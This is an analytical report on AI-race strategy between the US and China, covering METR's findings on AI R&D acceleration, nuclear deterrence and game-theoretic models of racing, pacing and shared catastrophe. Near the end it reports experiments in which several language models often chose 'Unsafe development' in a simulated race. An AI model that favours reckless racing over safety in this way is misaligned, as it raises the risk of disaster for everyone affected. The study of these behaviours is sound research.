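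METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined the loop at a leading company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to build models) did not explain the speedup. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

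A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out. Part of the progress comes from larger training runs, so if AI causes the doubling by improving algorithms alone, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally,

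rate of algorithmic progress = √(labour × compute for experiments).

With compute unchanged, doubling the rate of progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra puts the present increase at around tenfold, close to the twelvefold speed-up Anthropic staff informally report. If the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

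METR's measurements of public models are consistent with this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of tasks that a model completes on half of its attempts, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025 and now reach 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and they are doubling about every 3.6 months.

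Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of whether AI is speeding up its progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that the lab found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The lab's newest model scored above the long-run trend, which the lab credited to more compute and investment. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains.

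The two statements may be about different things. The October finding compared capability with its past trend, while Kavukcuoglu was also explaining a faster release schedule of four models in five weeks. A lab can release models more often without improving them faster. The October finding seems the better guide to the period it covers because it rests on a measured rate, but that rate may have changed since.

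METR's estimate for Anthropic also has weaknesses. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The models also do worse on less well-defined work. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the task horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

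None of this settles whether the leader's advantage will grow, because followers can also use AI in their research. The outcome may depend on compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the Anthropic findings rule out the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would prevent any large speed-up, but don't rule out that such a shortage will limit progress later. If it does, whoever has the most compute will have the advantage. American firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10%, according to Kahl (2026), in *The Myth of the AI Race*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. This gap in compute is probably the strongest reason to expect an American lead to grow.

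### How far behind are the followers?

For now the followers are close. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) found that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale in benchmark scores. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a larger gap in cybersecurity, where a lead may matter more to a military.

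These figures could understate the American lead. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that American companies have stronger unreleased models and run them with far more compute than customers can buy. But Chinese firms may also hold back their best models.

If progress speeds up, a lead that stays the same in months can still grow in capability. Three months would bring as much progress as six months used to if the pace doubled, and as much as two and a half years used to if it rose tenfold. On METR's current trend, a model three months ahead could handle tasks about 1.8 times as long, and one seven months ahead almost four times as long. These differences are useful but hardly decisive. The case for a decisive lead therefore depends on progress becoming much faster than it is now, and on the leader keeping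 its discoveries secret from rivals while that happens.

An AI lead may be difficult to keep. A follower can study released models and steal unreleased ones. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note the argument that espionage would make any advantage short-lived. But a stolen model would be worth less to a country without the chips to run many copies of it.

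### From better models to dominance

If AI greatly accelerated technology in general, a lead of even two or three years could bring weapons and factories that a rival could not match. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

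Fearon doubts that an AI lead would become decisive so quickly. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm requires factories, supply chains and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. A military then has to learn to use the swarm. He allows that AI could greatly strengthen conventional forces, at least for a time, if it let one side disable the other's communications while protecting its own.

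The United States and China are competing in advanced models, computing infrastructure, worldwide adoption, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons, and an edge in one of these does not automatically bring an edge in the others. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, therefore thinks the most plausible result is an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with American firms ahead in the most advanced services and Chinese firms ahead in cheap, widely used systems and physical machines. His view fits the present industry well. It is less persuasive about a future AI that could do most research and engineering itself, since a lead in that technology might carry over into all the others.

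Even a very large advantage does not always let one country control another. Mateusz cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents and still failed to get the political result it wanted. But in those wars the United States was trying to decide who governed a country. A country leading in AI that wanted only to stop a rival's AI programme would need much less control.

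### Nuclear retaliation and sabotage

China already has nuclear weapons, and Fearon argues in his chapter that AI is unlikely to make them useless. The country leading in AI would need either a first strike that destroyed all of them or a nearly perfect defence against those that survived.

To carry out a first strike, the country with the AI lead would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment, in an operation that nobody can rehearse. If there were 100 targets and each attack had an independent 99% chance of success, the chance of destroying all of them would be only 37%. Even at 99.9%, there would be nearly a one in ten chance that at least one target survived. The defender can make the task harder by using decoys and by disconnecting its command systems from outside networks to protect them from hacking.

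Even a perfect missile shield would not fully protect the leader from nuclear attack, since a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's cities or release them from undersea drones near its ports. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently partly because it worried about American missile defences.

North Korea shows how much protection a small nuclear arsenal can give. It has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States can neither invade it safely nor make it give up its weapons. Fearon compares war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent.

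The best argument that an AI lead could be decisive is that nobody knows what a superintelligence could do. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he thinks the scenario fanciful. Rendall and colleagues cite a comparison between our position and that of gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. A sudden breakthrough might also arrive before a government had built countermeasures. Still, a planner relying on such a lead would have to risk losing several cities if an untested system failed the first time it was used.

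Sabotage is a less dependable response to a rival's lead. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop an AI programme, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. They doubt that either country would start a war over research that looked harmless, but think one might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

Nuclear weapons protect a state's survival much better than they protect its markets or its influence abroad. An AI lead could therefore be enormously profitable and still leave the loser able to punish the winner. In that case, the repeated game would continue.

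### The American nuclear monopoly

The nearest historical test is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from August 1945 to August 1949. Others besides von Neumann wanted to use it before it ended. The philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, suggested in 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to build the bomb.

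President Truman did not attack, and its nuclear monopoly gave the United States less power than one might expect. It had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948 despite the American bomb. The lead also ended sooner than American intelligence analysts expected. They had thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but spies had given the Soviet Union an American design.

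The United States' early lead in nuclear weapons did not become final dominance, partly because it chose not to use them against the Soviet Union and partly because it could not be sure of an easy victory. An AI lead could grow faster, since bombs were slow to make and did not help to design better bombs, whereas a company with enough chips can run thousands of copies of a new model at once and use them for research. But an AI lead could also be harder to turn into dominance, because today's rival powers can answer an attack with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union did not have in 1947.

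How long dominance lasts makes a great difference to restraint. Suppose breaking out brings 10 a year for n years, after which the rival catches up and both race for ever at 1 a year. Restraint, worth 3 a year, is then stable if

δⁿ ≥ (10 − 3)/(10 − 1) = 7/9.

| Dominance lasts | Restraint is stable if the yearly discount factor is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.78 |
| 4 years | 0.94 |
| 10 years | 0.975 |
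| For ever | No discount factor is high enough |

If an AI lead brings one year of dominance, cooperation depends on the ordinary grim-trigger condition with a large temptation to defect. A lead as long as the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 requires a very patient government, but cooperation can still hold because the loser eventually recovers and can retaliate.

### What Washington and Beijing say

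American leaders often talk as if AI were a race that one country could win. The Trump administration called its July 2025 action plan *Winning the AI Race*, and in September 2026 Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues report. Paul Triolo writes in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025) that American officials act on the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive strategic advantage.

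The action plan itself is vaguer. It predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, and it compares the contest to the space race. The United States won that race without gaining any lasting power over the Soviet Union. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip. Kahl explains the decision as a bet that the sales would earn money and spread American technology without endangering the lead. A government that expected the winner to dominate the loser permanently would be unlikely to take that bet, although commercial lobbying can also produce policies that don't match what officials believe.

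Chinese official documents focus more on using AI throughout the economy. The State Council's *AI Plus* guidelines of August 2025 set targets of more than 70% adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. That worry about exclusion doesn't imply a belief that one country will win outright. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that the ultimate goal was superintelligence.

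Outside observers mostly see little sign that Beijing is racing for a decisive lead in AI. Mateusz found no clear statement from the Communist Party on whether it would pursue AI that could bring world domination, and repeats a criticism that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission cited no evidence of such an intention. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Triolo believes that officials in Beijing know the American argument but have probably not thought through its implications. These judgments rest on public statements and visible spending, and a government that did believe an AI lead would be final would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

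### If only one side believes in a final prize

If Washington is 80% confident of each of the four conditions and Beijing is 60% confident, breaking out is worth 4.7 a round to Washington and 2.2 to Beijing, while restraint is worth 3 to both. Beijing would hold back if Washington did, but Washington would race. Beijing would then have to race too, because holding back alone is the worst outcome, so restraint would end even though only one side preferred to break out.

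If one power believes an AI lead would be decisive, its view of what its rival believes also matters. If American officials thought Beijing saw AI as an ordinary industry, they would have less reason to fear a sudden Chinese breakout. That would leave only their own temptation to win, and they could slow down for safety at less risk. But if they assumed Beijing secretly agreed with them, they might read every new Chinese data centre as preparation for a breakout. Chinese officials, who saw nothing unusual in building one, might not understand the alarm.

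A huge American AI project would also suggest to Chinese officials that an AI lead really would be decisive. Even if they remained sceptical, they would have to worry about what a government that expected final victory might do next. Triolo warns that if Beijing thought American firms were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan, which makes most of those firms' advanced chips.

Better information would not necessarily help. Sarah Kreps argues (in Kreps and colleagues) that the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, and that a faster and more open race could be safer because it would give both sides the same expectations. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is itself the danger because it rewards cutting corners on safety. And better information would support restraint only if it showed that a lead would be temporary.

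A sceptical government can change the believer's calculation. If China made its nuclear forces so visibly secure that Washington's confidence in overcoming them fell from 80% to 30%, the chance that all four conditions held would drop from 41% to 15%. Breaking out would then be worth 2.4 a round to the United States, less than the 3 from restraint, even if American officials kept all their other beliefs about AI. But Fearon warns that an arms build-up meant to restore deterrence brings dangers of its own.

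## Can shared fear of disaster hold rivals back?

If the leader in an AI race built a system it could not control, the disaster could ruin both sides, so both have a reason to slow down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes two heads of AI companies who said in January 2026 that they would like to. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

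Theorists disagree about whether fear of a shared disaster could restrain rivals without an enforcer. In some models a greater danger makes restraint easier, and in another it makes no difference.

### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

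Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth es to it. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster rises by ε. The two effects balance when es/μ = 1/2, which gives

s = μ/(2e).

With μ and e both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, it ends in disaster 80% of the time. The race can become more dangerous when teams know more, as the chances of disaster for two teams show.

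| What each team knows | e = 1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

A team takes more risks when it knows it is weak, and cuts back on safety to stay ahead when it knows a rival is close behind.

Fear of disaster restrains these teams. Enmity, e, measures how bad a rival's success is compared with a disaster, so it falls as the disaster gets worse. If a team's own success is worth 100 and a rival's is worth 0, e is 1 when a disaster is also worth 0, and 0.5 when a disaster is worth −100. But each team chooses only once, so none can slow down in the hope that another will follow.

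### Racing or pacing

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that observe and respond to each other. Each firm can develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1 and can change its speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. The point it has reached is the safety threshold, the most advanced AI that anyone knows how to handle. If either firm goes beyond it, both face a hazard, a chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends all profits.

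A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. The firms can race at full speed, or pace themselves by moving exactly as fast as the threshold, which carries no risk. With a discount rate of r and a constant hazard λ (lambda), the value of each course, per unit of current profit, is

both pace: 1/[r − g(α − β)]

both race: 1/[r − (α − β) + λ].

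Pacing together is better if λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that paces while its rival races gives up more, because only its own growth slows. It would still pace, for as long as it stayed ahead, if λ were above (1 − g)α. These two cutoffs separate three regimes.

| Hazard | What can be an equilibrium | With α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing | Below 0.5 |
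| Between the cutoffs | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing | Above 1 |

The hazard may grow as the firms get further ahead of safety research. In that case, Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the growing hazard.

Their main example has an effective hazard of 0.9, between the cutoffs, and a discount rate of 3. If one unit of time is ten years, that is a hazard of 9% a year and a discount rate of 30% a year. One firm starts at the safety threshold with a small lead. If it slows down, its rival needs two years to catch up.

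| Leader | Rival | Value to the leader, in years of current profit |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Races | 3.45 |
| Slows down | Catches up, then paces too | 3.70 |
| Slows down, then races once caught | Races throughout | 3.40 |

The leader should slow down if it expects the rival to do the same, and race otherwise. The danger is the same in both cases. Both firms would prefer the equilibrium in which both slow down, but neither can bring it about alone, much as in a stag hunt.

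A higher hazard and faster safety research both favour pacing. Patience does too if the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, because most of the danger then comes late in a race. If the hazard is constant, patience doesn't affect the cutoffs.

Restraint also has to begin early enough. With a constant hazard of 9% a year, two evenly matched firms that have already passed the threshold will pause only if safety research can catch up within about 15 months. If it would take longer, they do better by continuing to race, because they would give up growth by waiting while the danger continued.

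### How long a breach can stay hidden

Firms can also sustain pacing with a grim trigger, under which both race forever once either departs from the agreed speed. This works if, at every stage, each firm prefers pacing together to racing together. The proof requires the hazard never to exceed (1 − g)α, so that a firm would carry out its threat to race, but above that level pacing needs no threat.

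The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees the other's progress at once. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's new models stay secret until it releases them, after a fixed lag. A firm that breaks the agreement can race unseen for that long, and its rival can't undo the resulting lead. The longest lag at which pacing can last depends heavily on how great the danger is. The figures below use the same example with a constant hazard.

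| Hazard per year | Longest detection lag |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 6% | 11 months |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6 years |
| 10% or more | Any |

Outside evaluators who can examine unreleased AI models, as METR did at Anthropic, would shorten the lag. But the years in the table are long partly because this model assumes that a secret lead only raises profits and can't be used to disarm a rival, and that an unreleased system does no harm. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models two countries, comes closer to the fear of breakout. In its model, an agreement between equals holds only if the lead needed for a decisive breakout is long enough. Faster responses and cheaper monitoring can make it last longer.

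### When backward induction makes firms stop

*Racing to Ruin*, the earlier of the two papers, models a simpler choice. Each of two firms develops AI at full speed until it decides to stop, after which it can never restart. Developing more advanced AI is dangerous but using existing AI is not, so the danger ends only when both firms have stopped.

Once a firm's rival has stopped developing the technology, continuing raises the firm's profits at rate α but exposes it to the hazard λ, so it stops when λ exceeds α. If both firms are still going at that point and firm A stops, firm B will stop for the same reason as soon as it notices. A can predict this, so it can safely stop first. When each firm immediately sees what the other does, neither develops the technology any further in any equilibrium.

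Backward induction leads both firms to stop here, because the last firm still racing has its own reason to stop, whereas in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma it led both players to defect from the start. Competition still takes the technology further than one firm would. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms may continue for up to 3.5 units of time, while a firm whose rival never started would stop after 1.9.

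Slow detection can undo this result. While A waits for B to notice that A has stopped racing, B pulls ahead and the danger continues. Suppose the discount rate is 10% a year, α is 0.5, β is 0.25 and the hazard is 1, which means a 63% chance of disaster within a year of racing.

| Course of action | Value in years of current profit |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| Stop first, and the rival notices after 1 year on average | 4.7 |
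| Stop first, and the rival notices after 20 years on average | 1.07 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.18 |

Stopping first beats racing if the average lag is shorter than

(λ − α + β)/(rα),

which is 15 years here. With a longer lag, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, although stopping together remains one too. A higher hazard raises the limit, so greater danger again helps restraint. Even with faster detection, each firm would rather the other stopped first, and both may hold out for a while. When news travels fast enough, the expected delay is at most roughly proportional to the lag.

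### Trust in the rival's rationality

The argument also requires each firm to believe its rival will respond sensibly. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose the rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. With the same numbers, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks its rival is to be rational.

| Average detection lag | Every equilibrium is a race if trust is below | Stopping and racing are both equilibria | Stopping first pays if trust is above |
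|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7% | 7–30% | 30% |
| 2 years | 9% | 9–17% | 17% |
| 15 months | 11% | 11–13% | 13% |
| 3 months | 6% | – | 6% |

In the middle zone, rational firms can stop together on an agreed date, but neither would stop alone in the hope that the other would follow. In the high-trust zone, it is still possible that neither of two rational firms ever stops, but this is unlikely. With a two-year lag and 50% trust, the chance is at most 4%.

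Faster detection makes it safer to stop first, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it also makes an agreed date harder to keep, because each firm can race a little longer while it waits for proof that the other has stopped. A firm that thinks its rival is about 8% likely to be rational could stop on an agreed date if the average detection lag were four years. If the lag fell below about 2.3 years, every equilibrium would be a race. Stopping would become possible again only if the lag fell below about seven months.

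The required trust is low because racing in this example would very likely end in disaster. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1 and the lag is two years, every equilibrium is a race unless trust is at least 38%, so a one-in-three chance that Beijing or Washington would respond sensibly would be too low.

Two features of the model matter for AI. A government can usually restart a programme it has stopped, and Fudenberg and Koh note that the limit on how far a race goes then disappears. Threats to resume could support earlier stopping, but they could also sustain a longer race. And if existing systems remain dangerous after development stops, only the extra danger from going further counts against continuing. A firm then stops when its growth in profits falls below

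(yearly rise in the hazard)/(r + λ).

If the hazard rises by 2 percentage points a year and the discount rate r is 10%, a firm that gains 7% a year from going further would stop at a hazard of 10% but keep racing at 30%. Fudenberg and Koh describe a firm in the second case as having "nothing left to lose".

### Does shared ruin cancel out?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much darker conclusion about the last stage of a race. Two sides are both close to deploying AGI. It is safe with probability π, in which case the side that deploys first gains V and the other gets nothing. Otherwise both suffer a loss of D. Deploying costs I. The payoffs are

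deploy first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follow: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels. Deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. Suppose π is 0.6, V is 100, I is 10 and D is 200. Deploying first is worth −30 and following is worth −80, so each side rushes to deploy a system that it expects to do more harm than good. Raising D to 1,000 changes the payoffs to −350 and −400, but the difference is still 50. Tan calls the range of values of V in which both sides rush to deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it widens as D grows. The Lowy Institute essay applies this logic to Washington and Beijing.

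Tan contrasts the AGI race with nuclear deterrence. A state that does not launch a nuclear attack can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to wait. Holding back from AGI does not give a side the same safety, because its rival deploys anyway.

That last step is where the models part company. Tan compares deploying first with following a rival that deploys, and leaves out the possibility that both wait. Suppose instead that when one side waits, the other also waits with probability q, and that nothing happens if neither deploys. Deploying first is then better only if

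πV − I > q(1 − π)D.

The disaster now affects the choice again, by an amount that depends on q, and a larger disaster gives each side more reason to wait. With D at 200, a side should wait if it thinks its rival is at least 63% likely to wait too, while with D at 1,000, 13% is enough.

Whether shared fear restrains rivals also depends on how the follower fares if its rival builds safe AGI. Tan sets this payoff at zero, but a conquered state could do much worse.

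| Follower's loss if the rival's AGI is safe | Chance of matching restraint needed, D = 200 | Chance needed, D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63% | 13% |
| 100 | 79% | 24% |
| As much as in the disaster | 85% | 65% |

Fear of defeat makes restraint harder, though in every row a larger disaster still makes it easier. Giving the follower a share of the prize has a different effect. If it receives a fraction f, the value of V at which deploying first becomes worthwhile rises from I/π to

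I/[(1 − 2f)π].

A quarter share doubles it, and with an equal split nobody wants to go first. Tan therefore recommends sharing the prize. But if q is zero, D still cancels out for any value of f, so sharing reduces the temptation without making anyone more responsive to the danger.

*Racing to Ruin* contains Tan's result as a special case. In the earlier example, against a rival that will never stop, racing is worth 1.18 years of profit and stopping is worth 0.74. Racing remains better at any level of hazard, because the risk of disaster is the same either way. Tan is right that fear cannot restrain a side that is certain its rival will go ahead. But Tan's broader claim that the size of the disaster is irrelevant depends on that certainty. Tan defends the claim by saying that the race is already under way, whereas the RAND model describes a choice made before the race starts. However, two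 governments can change their plans during a race, provided each can see that the other has done so.

Cancellation also requires the disaster to be equally likely whoever deploys. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams respond to a worse disaster even though none can influence another's choice, because a team that cuts safety makes its own victory more dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes labs that each add to a common danger but consider only the part that their own speed creates. The danger still restrains them, but much less than both would want. In an illustrative calculation, two such labs get through the most dangerous stage of development in 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Under a common speed limit, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance.

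Fear can even speed up a race. If one side thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.6 and its rival's with probability 0.5, it sees deploying first as a way to also prevent a more dangerous deployment. Tan calls this added benefit the "saviour premium" and calculates it as the difference in safety multiplied by D, the harm from a disaster. Here the difference is 0.1, so the premium is 20 when D is 200 and 100 when D is 1,000. If each side believes it is the more careful one, a worse disaster gives both more reason to hurry. A government that thought its rival was more careful would have a reason to wait, but few governments think that.

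For the same reason, Tan doubts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would stop a race. The accident would raise each side's estimate of D but not remove the incentive to go first. This view is too pessimistic if the accident also changes what each side expects of the other. In the example with D at 200, raising q from 50% to 70% would make both sides wait, even if neither changed its estimate of D.

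### From firms to states

Fudenberg and Koh study profit-maximising firms in both of their models, and suggest only in footnotes that the results might apply to the United States and China. Some differences between firms and governments would favour restraint. In a disaster, a firm in these models loses only its future profits, while a government should also count its citizens' lives. Fudenberg and Koh note that counting such losses would make pacing easier to sustain.

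Other differences have the opposite effect. In their models, a firm that falls behind still earns something and can catch up. But a state that expected a rival's lead to become permanent would see a detection lag as time in which it could lose everything, so the six years in the earlier table would do little to reassure it.

The firms in the pacing example also agree about the danger. Suppose two governments faced the same payoffs, but one put the yearly hazard at 9% and the other at 4%. The more worried government would prefer mutual pacing to a race, and the other would prefer the race. A grim trigger couldn't keep the less worried government pacing, because the punishment would be the race it already prefers.

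## How do people and language models behave in AI race games?

Theories of AI races usually assume that players can work out which strategy would benefit them most. Some researchers have tested this assumption by having people play simplified races, and others have done the same with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Officials and analysts have also acted out AI crises in exercises.

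### The payoffs in a race experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the study. Each person ran a company in a race against one other participant. Each round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it forward 1.5 steps. They could see each other's past moves and progress. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds.

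Players earned these points in each round, with the row player's points first.

| | Rival is Safe | Rival is Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, and players who tied got 50 each. But a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers faced no such risk and kept the points they had earned in each round.

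A single round of this game is not a prisoner's dilemma, because two Unsafe players get 2 each and two Safe players only 1. It is the game that Oye called Deadlock. The dilemma comes from the risk that builds up over the race. Two players who are always Safe can each expect

100/2 + 9 × 1 = 59,

while two who are always Unsafe can each expect

(1 − p)(100/2 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − p),

where p is the maximum risk. Safety is therefore better for both once p is above 1 − 59/68, or about 13%.

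The table compares these two constant plans. A player who always plays Safe against an Unsafe rival expects 5.4 points at every level of risk. The last column shows how confident a player must be that the rival will play Safe before Safe is the better plan.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | Never enough |
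| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 68% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 3% |

At the two higher risks, the game is a stag hunt if players can only choose between always playing Safe and always playing Unsafe. But players can change their moves during the race. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a player can play Unsafe once and then Safe to the end, winning by half a step at little risk. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, this is worth about 97 points. Always playing Safe is therefore never an equilibrium, and a Safe player has to be ready to respond.

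Fernández Domingos and Han also considered two versions of tit-for-tat, one starting Safe and the other Unsafe. With these and the two constant plans available, the only equilibrium at 90% is for both players to use the version that starts Safe. At 10% and 60%, the only equilibria have both players Unsafe from the first round. One reason for the result at 90% is that a tit-for-tat player who starts Safe against a constantly Unsafe rival stays half a step behind, and so wins no prize but also faces no setback. That player can expect 16.6 points, compared with 6.8 for being Unsafe throughout.

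### What people did

After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. The 10% group, which the researchers added after seeing the first results, was significantly less safe than the other two. People's willingness to take risks, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict how they played the race.

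Surprisingly, people were no safer at 90% than at 60%, even though the confidence needed to be Safe falls from 68% to 3%. Inexperience may explain this, because each person played only one race, and the students in Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiments also responded only loosely to incentives in their first game.

The rival's last move was a better guide to what people did, and they seem to have played something like tit-for-tat. In one analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. The link was weaker in another analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs, and for players who had just chosen Safe it fell just short of statistical significance.

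The experiment gives only weak evidence that falling behind made people less safe, weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, equivalent to a rise in probability from 50% to 57%. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers excluded each player's first move (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimate changed direction, and players who were further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. It is still plausible that a trailing side takes more risks.

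The prize was just £2. A setback also hurt only the winner, so the experiment leaves out the main reason for shared fear in an AI race. A government might act more cautiously than these players if it thought either side's mistake could ruin both countries. But losing was fairly harmless in the experiment, and a government would have more reason to take risks if it expected losing to let a rival dominate it for good.

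### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the two-player race, each against a copy of itself. Five of the seven are small, low-cost versions, although the paper describes them all as frontier models.

In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Google models ranged from 73% to 83%, and people chose it 56% of the time. The models also differed in how they responded to risk. The figures below cover whole races, but those for people exclude the first round. The last row shows what an evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread through a population, predicts.

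| Share of Unsafe choices | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
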